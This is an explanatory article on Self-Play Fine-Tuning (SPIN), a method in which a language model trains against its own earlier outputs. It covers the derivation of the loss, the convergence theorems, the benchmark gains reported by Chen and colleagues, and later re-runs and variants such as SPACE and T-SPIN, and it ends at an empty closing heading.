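# Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) and the claim that weak language models become strong without new labels

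## How SPIN trains a model against its earlier self

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a language model further on a dataset it has already learned from. The model writes its own answers to the dataset's prompts and is then trained to prefer the dataset's answers to its own. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles released the method in January 2024 and presented it that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In the introduction to *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a weak model can improve itself without additional human-annotated data, and they concluded that it can.

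SPIN needs a dataset of prompts with good answers, but it doesn't need additional answers, ratings of the model's output, or help from a larger model. Chen and colleagues call the dataset's answers human responses, but a model wrote the ones in their main experiment, so "reference response" is a safer name.

"Weak" and "strong" have exact meanings in learning theory. Chen and colleagues trace their goal back to boosting, a line of work from around 1990 that combines many weak learners, each slightly better than chance, into a predictor with any desired accuracy. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) is a closer model for SPIN's title, and Zixiang Chen and Quanquan Gu co-wrote both papers. The 2021 study concerns a classifier that has to tell apart two overlapping clouds of points. Frei, Zou and colleagues proved that a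 weak classifier, meaning one whose error rate starts below a certain constant, can label new points itself, train on those labels and become a strong one, with an error rate arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The SPIN paper borrows the terms "weak" and "strong" without their definitions and sets no threshold for either. In practice, "weak" refers to a model after ordinary fine-tuning and "strong" to the same model after SPIN. The paper supports the claim of improvement with benchmark scores and a theorem about where training stops. Its use of the terms also differs from that in "weak-to-strong" research such as Burns and colleagues' 2023 work, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, because SPIN involves a single model throughout.

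### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. So for every prompt, a model with weights $\theta$ defines a probability distribution $p_\theta(y|x)$ over all possible answers, and it writes an answer by sampling from that distribution. These products are tiny, so researchers use their natural logarithms, measured in nats. For example, a 200-token answer in which each token has probability one half has a log-probability of about −139 nats. Adding one nat to the log-probability multiplies the probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

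Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

the average negative log-probability of the reference responses. The theory treats those responses as samples from a target distribution, $p_{\text{data}}(y|x)$. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain in their tutorial survey, minimising this loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the target to the model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another distribution $q$:

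$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero only when the two are equal.

In theory, SFT already has the same target as SPIN. But Chen and colleagues argue that, in practice, more SFT on the same data does little for a model already fine-tuned on it, and can make it worse, even while the model's answers remain visibly poorer than the reference responses. The SFT loss contains no term for the model's own answers.

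Direct preference optimization (DPO) does have such a term. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from triples of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is much simpler than earlier preference training because it needs no reward model (a second network that scores answers), but someone still has to choose the better answer in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues had people in mind for this, though others have used a stronger model.

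### One round

SPIN gets its pairs without that judgement. One iteration goes like this:

1. The opponent, which is the model as the previous iteration left it, writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. At iteration 0 the opponent is the SFT model.
2. A script pairs each $y'$ with the reference response $y$ to the same prompt.
3. The main player, a copy of the model with weights free to change, trains on the pairs until it scores reference responses above the opponent's answers.
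4. The main player's weights become the next opponent's, and the cycle starts again.

The code that Chen and colleagues released generates all of an iteration's answers before that iteration's training begins. Each record holds two short conversations with the same prompt, one under the key "real" and one under "generated". The code's one departure from the plain recipe is that after iteration 0 it also trains on the previous iteration's pairs.

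The paper illustrates a round of training with a question about the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The reference response says it lacks access to current data but that buses have historically been the most popular. The SFT model's answer gives 55% for cars, 23% for public transport, 12% for bikes and 10% for walking, figures the model probably made up. After a round of training, the new model's answer opens with a disclaimer like the one in the reference response and describes the options without percentages. The training pair recorded only which answer came from the dataset, and nobody had marked the percentages as wrong.

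The model does less well in another example from the paper's appendix. Asked how economic growth in Horsham compares with that of nearby towns, the iteration-2 model gives the disclaimer and then cites a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC, with a growth forecast of 2.3% a year. The reference response contains no figures. The model had learned how such answers open more reliably than it had learned to leave out figures, which is a risk with any method that learns by telling two sources apart.

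### Deriving the loss

It helps to begin with a judge and a writer as two separate things. The judge is a function $f(x,y)$ that should be high for reference responses and low for the opponent's answers. A good judge makes the average gap $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)-f(x,y')]$ large. (The largest gap that any judge in a given class can reach is a standard distance between distributions, an integral probability metric.) Chen and colleagues train the judge on a slightly more general objective. They minimise

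$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a convex function that decreases as the gap grows.

The writer's task is to produce answers with high scores. With no other constraint, it would pile all its probability onto whichever answer the judge happened to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the opponent, $p_t$. For each prompt the writer's distribution $p$ should maximise

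$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[f(x,y)\right]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_t).$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat p(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_t(y|x)\exp\!\big(f(x,y)/\lambda\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\hat p$ into the objective, which becomes $-\lambda\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)+\lambda\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is greatest, at zero, when $p=\hat p$.

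The update multiplies each answer's probability under the opponent by $\exp(f/\lambda)$, up to a constant, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller change. If one answer scores 0.1 above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 with $\lambda=0.1$, but by only about 10% with $\lambda=1$.

Two difficulties remain. There are two things to train, and $\hat p$ may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce. One substitution deals with both. Solving the formula for the score gives $f=\lambda\log(\hat p/p_t)+\lambda\log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels whenever one answer's score is subtracted from another's, a cancellation that Rafailov and colleagues had already used to derive DPO. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the judge to scores of the form

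$$f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)},$$

with $p_\theta$ itself a language model. Put this score back into the update and $p_t\exp(f/\lambda)$ becomes $p_t\cdot p_\theta/p_t$, which is just $p_\theta$. The best writer against this judge is the network that defines the judge. Once the judge has finished training, the next opponent already exists, and step 4 of the round is only a copy. What remains is a single loss over a single set of weights:

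$$L_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_t(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

The simplest choice for $\ell$ would be linear, $\ell(t)=-t$, which gives back the plain average gap, but training could lower this loss forever by driving the scores of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss, $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$, which never drops below zero and flattens out as the gap widens. Once $t$ reaches 5, a pair's gradient is less than 1% of what it would be under the linear loss, so training gains very little by widening the gap further. The DPO paper gives some experimental support for this choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO that weights every pair equally, as the linear loss does, could make a language model degenerate.

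### A worked example

At the start of a round, the main player and the opponent are identical, so for any pair of responses both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the reference response by 2 nats and lowers that of the opponent's answer by 3, the gap is 5 nats. With $\lambda=0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used for most of their training, the gap is scaled to 0.5 and the loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-0.5})=0.474$.

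| Change for the reference response | Change for the opponent's answer | Gap | SPIN loss | SFT loss on the reference response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | no change |
| +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 | falls by 2 |
| −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 | rises by 1 |

In the last row, the reference response has become less likely, which would increase the SFT loss. The SPIN loss is still the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap.

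This happens in real training runs. When Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-ran SPIN in *SPACE*, the gap widened during iteration 0 as intended, but only because the scores of the opponent's answers fell faster than those of the reference responses.

A related problem is that SPIN scores a response by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the opponent. The model samples its answers according to $p_\theta$, and a high ratio does not imply a high probability. If the reference response starts at a log-probability of −150 nats and the opponent's answer at −100, the changes in the table's second row move them to −148 and −103. The reference response now has the better score, but its log-probability is still 45 nats lower. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, found this mismatch in nearly half the samples in iteration 1 of their own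 SPIN run.

The two papers share a lead author and propose replacements for SPIN, so the researchers had a reason to look for faults in it. Still, the algebra allows both effects, and some mismatch would be expected early on because the opponent's answers are sampled from the model that training starts from. A falling SPIN loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more likely to write something like the reference responses.

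### How SPIN differs from DPO

When SPIN uses the logistic loss, its formula has the same form as DPO's. The reference response replaces the preferred answer, the opponent's answer replaces the rejected one, and the opponent serves as the frozen model in the denominators. The derivations differ, though. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' rewards. Its loss measures how badly the model being trained predicts people's recorded choices. SPIN has no recorded choices to predict, and its loss instead measures how badly the main player distinguishes reference responses from the opponent's answers.

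Chen and colleagues call SPIN and DPO fundamentally different. They say that DPO is designed as a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, while SPIN replaces its opponent every round and needs only the SFT dataset. They add that SPIN also works with other convex decreasing losses, with which it would no longer resemble DPO. Zeng and colleagues, however, say that SPIN builds a synthetic preference dataset at each iteration and "runs DPO" on it. Their description seems right for a single iteration. The data format in Chen and colleagues' code follows that of UltraFeedback Binarized, a preference dataset, and the training files have "prefs" in their names.

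The most important difference between SPIN and DPO is how pairs are labelled. SPIN always treats the reference response as the better answer, so no one has to judge the pairs, but the labels can be wrong. If the reference response contains an arithmetic slip and the model's answer is correct, someone labelling pairs for DPO can pick the model's answer, while SPIN would train the model away from it.

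The set-up also resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and a second, the judge, learns to tell them from real data. With a linear loss, the objective for SPIN's judge reduces to that of the Wasserstein GAN, a well-known variant. Zeng and colleagues place SPIN within adversarial imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert by playing against a judge of this kind. Those methods usually train two separate networks, whereas SPIN uses one language model at consecutive iterations for both roles. The opponent stays frozen throughout each round, so the main player trains against a fixed set of answers.

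## What the convergence theorems prove

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about repeated rounds of SPIN. Theorem 5.2 identifies the point at which training stops, and Theorem 5.4 gives the exact model an ideal round would produce. Neither theorem shows that a real training run reaches the target distribution. Theorem 5.4 even implies that, with the value of λ Chen and colleagues used in most rounds, ideal rounds would move the model away from that distribution.

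### Where training stops

Theorem 5.2 rests on two assumptions. The loss function $\ell$ must be convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, which is true of both the logistic and the linear loss. And some setting of the model's weights must reproduce the target distribution exactly. Two things then follow:

- If the opponent already matches the target, the main player can't lower the loss by changing, whatever the value of λ.
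- If the opponent doesn't match the target, there is some λ for which the main player can lower the loss by changing.

The proof of the first statement uses symmetry. When the opponent matches the target, the reference response and the opponent's answer are two draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged. If $g$ is the scaled gap between their scores, swapping turns $g$ into $-g$, so the loss equals the average of $\tfrac12[\ell(g)+\ell(-g)]$. Since $\ell$ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this is at least $\ell(0)$. A main player identical to the opponent has a loss of $\ell(0)$, so no other player can have a lower loss.

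For the second statement, Chen and colleagues consider a main player that jumps straight to the target. Let $h(\lambda)$ be its loss. At $\lambda=0$ every gap shrinks to zero, so $h(0)=\ell(0)$, the same loss as for a player that stays put. The slope at that point is

$$h'(0)=\ell'(0)\left[\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_t)+\text{KL}(p_t\|p_{\text{data}})\right].$$

Since $\ell'(0)$ is negative and both divergences are positive, $h$ drops below $\ell(0)$ as λ rises from zero. For a small enough positive λ, moving to the target distribution therefore gives a lower loss than keeping the current model.

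Chen and colleagues conclude that optimisation stops only when the model matches the target. This does not show that training ever stops. A ball in a frictionless bowl, for example, can rest only at the bottom, but it can roll back and forth through that point forever.

### What an ideal round does

Theorem 5.4 concerns the logistic loss. If a round of training finds the exact minimum, and the model is able to represent the result, the next opponent is

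$$p_{t+1}(y|x)\propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the chance that $a$ comes from the dataset and $b$ from the opponent is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,p_t(b)$, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,p_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the score gap $f(a)-f(b)$ equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two chances. The score that minimizes the loss is therefore $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$, up to a constant for each prompt. Setting this equal to SPIN's score, $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, gives the theorem.

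This also gives a value for "small enough" in Theorem 5.2. With $\lambda=1$, moving directly to the target produces exactly the best possible score. Because the loss of that move is convex in $\lambda$, it is lower than the loss of not moving for every $\lambda$ up to 1.

Taking logarithms and subtracting $\log p_{\text{data}}$ from both sides makes the effect of repeated rounds easier to see:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_{\text{data}}}=\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\log\frac{p_t}{p_{\text{data}}}+\text{constant}.$$

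Each ideal round multiplies the log-ratio of the model's probability to the target's by $1-1/\lambda$ and adds a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

The figures below are calculated from this formula and don't come from any of the papers. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The target gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the SFT model starts at 0.5 for each. The table shows the probability of A after each ideal round.

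| λ | Multiplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.941 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.999999 | about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | almost 1 |

With λ = 1, the model reaches the target in one round. With λ = 5, it approaches the target slowly, taking 14 rounds to raise the probability of A to 0.79. With λ = 0.5, it alternates between the same two values forever, and with λ below 0.5, the oscillations grow. With λ = 0.1, the first round raises the odds of A from 1 to about a million, far above the target odds of 4, and the second round reduces the probability of A to nearly zero.

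Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for iterations 0 to 2 and raised it to 5.0 only for the final iteration, 3. In discussing the theorem, they recommend a larger λ as the model nears the target, for stability. But if the earlier rounds had come anywhere near the exact minimum, the models would have swung from one extreme to the other. Instead, the reported benchmark gains shrank smoothly from round to round.

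So training must have stopped far short of the minimum. The learning rate was only 5 × 10⁻⁷ for iterations 0 and 1 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ afterwards, and each iteration made only two passes over its pairs. These settings probably accounted for much of the limit on how far each iteration moved the model, which the theory attributes to λ. The runs also reused the previous iteration's pairs, whereas Theorem 5.4 assumes that all the rejected answers come from the current opponent. Because of these differences, the theorem doesn't describe the reported runs or guarantee their results.

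### SPIN as adversarial imitation learning

Two years later, in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved convergence over many rounds. They recast SPIN as a game from adversarial imitation learning and call the judge's scores rewards.

The distance that the model ends up minimising depends on the loss and on the limits placed on the judge. With a linear loss and rewards capped at $\pm R$, the judge's best strategy is to give $+R$ to every answer that is more common under the target than under the model, and $-R$ to every answer that is less common. The resulting gap in average reward between the reference responses and the model's answers is $2R$ times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the logistic loss, Li and colleagues start from Theorem 5.4 and show that SPIN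 reduces the KL divergence. If λ is at least 1 and every round reaches its exact minimum, then

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_{t+1})\le\left(1-\frac1\lambda\right)\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_t).$$

The proof substitutes the update from Theorem 5.4 into the left-hand side, which gives $(1-1/\lambda)\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\|p_t)+\log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $p_t^{\,1-1/\lambda}\,p_{\text{data}}^{\,1/\lambda}$ over all answers. By Jensen's inequality, $Z$ is at most 1 when λ is at least 1, so $\log Z$ can't be positive.

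In the two-answer example, one round with λ = 5 cuts the divergence from 0.193 to 0.119 nats, a 38% reduction, while the bound guarantees at least 20%. A round with λ = 0.1 raises it to 2.27 nats. The bound does establish convergence, but it requires exact minimisation and a λ in the right range. Only the last of the four rounds that Chen and colleagues ran had such a λ.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the duality gap, which is how much the judge and the model could still gain in total if each switched to its best reply against the other's average play. After $K$ rounds the gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt K$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The result assumes a linear link, which corresponds to SPIN's linear loss, not the logistic loss used in practice. It also assumes bounded rewards, whereas SPIN's scores can grow without limit. The algorithm they analyse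 can also limit how much the judge changes between rounds, which SPIN doesn't do.

Even where those conditions hold, the bound covers the average of the $K$ models and not the last one, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. In practice people use the last model, which can be farther from the target than the average. In the λ = 0.5 row of the table, the models alternate between 0.5 and 0.941 and never settle, yet their average, 0.72, is closer to the target than either.

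Li and colleagues propose a variant of SPIN with bounded rewards, self-play imitation finetuning (SPIF). It replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the scores of reference responses towards +0.5 and the scores of the opponent's responses towards −0.5. When they re-ran SPIN for comparison, the size of its gradient fell from about 10⁴ to about 10⁻⁴, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. The logistic loss can flatten far from the target if the score gaps within training pairs grow wide enough, and the resulting vanishing gradient is easy to mistake for convergence.

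### Why SPIN might still beat SFT

SFT and SPIN have the same target, so under the assumptions of Theorem 5.2, exact SFT would reach it in a single round, without an opponent or λ. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect SPIN to beat SFT, and any advantage must come from the ways actual training departs from the theory.

One shortfall, as Zeng and colleagues point out, is that nobody can minimise the SFT loss exactly for models like these, because their loss surfaces aren't convex. They know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance. Two methods that would reach the same result under exact optimisation can therefore produce quite different models in practice.

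The theory also treats $p_{\text{data}}$ as a full distribution over answers, but the dataset holds only one reference response per prompt. For the two-answer prompt, it would hold either A or B and wouldn't show the 0.8/0.2 split. SFT on that example alone would push the recorded answer's probability to 1. SPIN's loss on a single pair of different answers has no minimum, because widening the gap between their log-probabilities always lowers it. Both methods rely on the model to generalise from similar prompts, which the theorems don't cover.

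Inverse reinforcement learning offers a reason to train against the model's own answers. It learns a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour, together with a policy that follows that reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) applies the idea to SFT datasets and shows that SPIN coincides with one version of it. The general argument is short. Suppose that the model's distribution is $p_r\propto p_0\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $p_0$ is the starting model, and choose the reward $r$ that makes the reference responses most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one response is

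$$\frac1\lambda\left(\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_r}\left[\nabla r(x,y')\right]\right).$$

The second term lowers the reward of answers the model would write, even though nobody has assumed those answers are bad. It appears because probabilities must sum to one, so making the reference response more likely takes probability from other responses.

This explains where self-generated negatives come from better than it explains why they would help. If the reward can be any function, the procedure is again maximum likelihood, and its ideal endpoint is the same as SFT's. The evidence for a benefit is experimental. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* cites reinforcement-learning tasks on which a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, using only demonstrations, beat plain imitation, the counterpart of SFT. Those results may not carry over to text generation, which Zeng and colleagues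 note is a simpler setting because each new token just extends the text, with no randomness in the environment.

Zeng and colleagues also describe work in which inverse reinforcement learning on a fixed SFT dataset kept answers diverse while maximising task performance. They consider this method a strong alternative to SFT, even without newly generated answers. If they are right, some of the benefit that people attribute to playing against an opponent may come from learning a reward.

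### Whether the loss goes flat

In *SPACE* (December 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (January 2026), Wang and colleagues argue that SPIN is unstable because its loss can become constant. As the opponent improves, the gap between its answers and the reference responses closes. Once the gap is gone, every setting of the weights is optimal, so the weights can drift during training. Both papers illustrate this with the case in which the opponent's answer is identical to the reference response.

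The claim is correct for an identical pair, because the two scores cancel and the loss is log 2 whatever the weights. But the theorems are about matching distributions, and two long answers from the same distribution rarely match word for word. When the distributions match, the logistic loss is not constant. It is strictly convex, so by the symmetry argument behind Theorem 5.2, any move away from the opponent raises the average loss. For example, if the opponent is at the target of 0.8/0.2 and the main player moves from there to 0.9/0.1, the average loss with λ = 1 rises from 0.693 to 0.719. It would stay the same only with a linear loss.

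The diagnosis may still be partly right. With λ = 0.1, the same move raises the loss by less than 0.0003, so the loss pulls the model back towards the target only very weakly. Once the distributions match, dataset answers are also statistically indistinguishable from generated ones, but because the dataset is finite, a large model can still lower its training loss by memorising which answers came from it. Together, these effects could make training unstable even if the loss is never constant.

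SPACE's remedy is to judge each response separately instead of by the gap. Write $s$ for $\log(p_\theta/p_t)$. With equal numbers of reference responses and generated answers, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-s(x,y)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{s(x,y')}\right)\right].$$

SPACE uses noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique for learning a distribution by distinguishing its samples from noise. It treats telling the two kinds of response apart as a plain classification problem, so, unlike SPIN, it penalizes lowering both scores together. In the earlier worked example, changes of +2 and −3 nats had the same SPIN loss as changes of −1 and −6 nats. Their SPACE losses are 0.18 and 1.32, respectively.

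Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss reaches its minimum at the target, and that a model already at the target stays there. They present the second property as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN with the logistic loss also has it, by Theorem 5.2. An ideal round of either method reaches the target, provided λ = 1 for SPIN. Any real difference between the methods must come from training that stops early or from limited data.

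*Triplets Better Than Pairs* introduces T-SPIN, which also addresses the mismatch between a response's score and its likelihood. T-SPIN removes the opponent's probabilities from the score, leaving the model's own log-probability. It also adds a third answer, $y_0$, written by the initial model. With the default settings, the loss after iteration 0 is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_\theta(y'|x)}\right)+0.1\,\ell\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_\theta(y_0|x)}\right)\right].$$

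The second term rewards the model for ranking the current opponent's answers above the initial model's, so it still provides a training signal when the opponent's answers match the reference responses.

The target is a resting point in SPIN, but generally not in T-SPIN, because T-SPIN leaves the opponent's probabilities out of the score. In the two-answer example, if the opponent is at the target and the initial model is at 0.5/0.5, minimising the T-SPIN loss exactly would move the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.54. In practice, the change still seems to help. T-SPIN's average benchmark score rose in every iteration that Wang and colleagues ran, and a version that put the opponent's probabilities back into the score did worse throughout.

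## The benchmark gains and later re-runs

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment on one model, zephyr-7b-sft-full. The AI company Hugging Face had built it by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a pretrained model with seven billion weights, for one epoch (a single pass) on Ultrachat200k, a set of 200,000 model-written dialogues. For SPIN, Chen and colleagues used only the first exchange from 50,000 of these dialogues, chosen at random.

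The SPIN experiments ran for four iterations of two epochs each. Iteration 0 used 50,000 pairs, and each later iteration used 100,000 because it included reused pairs. The paper reports that the whole run takes about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, with less than six of those hours spent generating answers.

### The 2024 scores

The main measure was the average over the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, then a widely used public ranking.

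| Test | Content | SFT model | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| Arc | school science questions | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| HellaSwag | plausible continuations | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
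| Winogrande | what a pronoun refers to | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| MMLU | knowledge of 57 subjects | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| Average | | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |

The average score on the six tests rose by 5 points, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for about 78% of the gain. Scores on MMLU and Winogrande fell slightly. More than half of the gain came in iteration 0. The last iteration added 0.19 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. GSM8K has little more than a thousand test problems, so its sampling error alone can shift the six-test average by about 0.2 points.

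Chen and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4 grades a model's answers out of 10. The model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.46 after iteration 0 and to 6.78 after iteration 2, the last iteration they report for this test. That put it above Vicuna-13B (6.57), a chat model nearly twice its size. Results on a few other reasoning tests mostly improved. For example, accuracy rose from 56.15% to 59.36% on questions about causes but fell from 96.0% to 94.4% on questions about sports.

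SPIN needed to beat the obvious alternative, more SFT. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT model on Ultrachat200k for one more epoch, its average score dropped to 57.23, with losses on four of the six tests. This is their main evidence that more SFT on this data could not improve the model further and that SPIN could.

They also compared SPIN with DPO. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged reached an average of 61.31. SPIN passed that in iteration 1 without any judgements. The two methods ended almost level on TruthfulQA, and SPIN's largest lead was on GSM8K, where it finished 5.5 points ahead. DPO still had something to add, though. When Chen and colleagues applied it after SPIN's last iteration, TruthfulQA rose by another 5 points and the reported average reached 64.05. (The six scores printed beside that figure actually average 64.74.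 The likeliest culprit is Winogrande, printed as 78.06; a score of about 73.9 would make the sum come out right.)

### What the ablations show

Chen and colleagues also ran iteration 0 for a single epoch with 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 prompts, and the average score improved with each increase. For comparison, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on all of Ultrachat200k for three epochs, and the second and third added less than one point. SPIN's starting model had already been fine-tuned on all 200,000 examples, so the comparison does not show that SPIN did with 50,000 examples what SFT could not do with 200,000.

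In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether longer training would do as well as new iterations by training on iteration 0's pairs for several more epochs. Most of the improvement came in the first two epochs, after which the scores levelled off below what iteration 1 achieved. They concluded that iterating is necessary.

That seems right in practice, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Iteration 1 uses new answers from a better opponent, but it also trains on twice as many pairs and replaces the frozen model in the loss. Replacing that model resets every score gap to zero, where the logistic loss has not yet flattened out. Any of these changes could restart progress. One could test the opponent's role by keeping the old answers and changing only the frozen model.

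### Repeating the experiment

Anyone who wants to reproduce these numbers has to match the versions of the starting model, the training data and the evaluation software. In the notes to their code, Chen and colleagues warn that Hugging Face has since replaced the SFT model they started from. People who load the new one need to generate their own answers, because the published ones came from the old model. In April 2024 they found that the training data they had uploaded was incorrect, and replaced it. They caution that different versions of the evaluation software give different scores, although they expect the trend to stay the same.

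The closest re-run is in the SPACE paper, where Wang and colleagues trained SPIN from the same named model, again on 50,000 Ultrachat200k prompts. They report an average over ten tests, six of which are the original ones. Averaging their scores on just those six allows a direct comparison:

| | SFT model | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
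| Chen and colleagues | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | not run |
| Wang and colleagues (SPACE) | 57.39 | 59.24 | 60.46 | 61.18 | 60.58 | 60.21 |

The gain is real at least up to iteration 2, where the re-run gains 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 in the original. After that, only the re-run declines. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues raised λ for their final iteration, since scores could decline more easily in a re-run that kept λ low.

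### How much of the gain was recovery

The SPACE paper also reports scores for Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 37.68 and the SFT model made from it scored 25.85, so Hugging Face's fine-tuning had apparently lowered the score by about 12 points. SPIN's best iteration brought it back to 36.62. The largest single gain in the SPIN paper therefore seems mostly to have recovered what was lost in the previous training stage. Over the original six tests, SPIN's best iteration was 3.8 points above the SFT model but only 1.8 above Mistral-7B.

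TruthfulQA is different. Mistral-7B scored 42.62 and the SFT model 43.67, and SPIN raised the score to as high as 52.85, close to the original result. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, extra SFT had barely changed this score, while DPO had raised it about as much as SPIN did. This is the best evidence that training against rejected answers does something that imitation alone does not, though it's less clear what. The test measures the probability a model gives to fixed true and false statements, so a model that has learned to prefer cautious answers could score higher without knowing more.

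If SPIN mainly repairs a weak SFT model, it should do little for a model that needs no repair. Wang and colleagues also ran it directly on Mistral-7B, where the ten-test average rose from 48.42 to a peak of 49.33, then fell to 48.57 by the end. The small gain fits that account, but the lack of SFT could also explain it. Chen and colleagues designed SPIN to start from an SFT model, and a model without that training may write answers so unlike the reference responses that it learns very little from telling them apart.

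### SPIN against a stronger SFT baseline

The T-SPIN paper casts doubt on the claim that further SFT could not improve the model. Wang and colleagues used a different set of ten tests, on which the SFT model scored 38.56. SPIN peaked at 41.14 in iteration 2 and fell to 40.62 by iteration 4. Two more epochs of SFT on the full 200,000 examples reached 42.01. SFT on only 50,000 examples, the same number SPIN had, reached 40.65, close to SPIN's final score.

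This set of tests puts SPIN at a disadvantage because it leaves out TruthfulQA and Arc, but that can't explain why the two papers disagree on GSM8K. More SFT on Ultrachat200k lowered the GSM8K score by about a point in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but raised it from 25.85 to 42.25 in the T-SPIN paper, well above anything SPIN reached in either paper. Differences in learning rate, prompt format or model version might account for this. One poor epoch of SFT is not enough to show that the model had nothing more to learn from the data.

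The T-SPIN and SPACE papers should not count as two independent re-runs. They share most of their authors, and their scores for SPIN at iteration 2 agree to the second decimal place on all eight tests they have in common, so those scores probably come from the same trained model. By iteration 4 the scores differ. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, SPIN scored 11.75 in the SPACE paper and 22.88 in the T-SPIN paper.

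Wang and colleagues present drops in average score of 0.5 points in the T-SPIN paper and 1.0 points in the SPACE paper as evidence that SPIN is unstable. An 11-point difference on one test moves a ten-test average by 1.1 points, which is more than either decline. These averages therefore don't establish that SPIN is unstable in later iterations, though it may well be.

### Three newer comparisons

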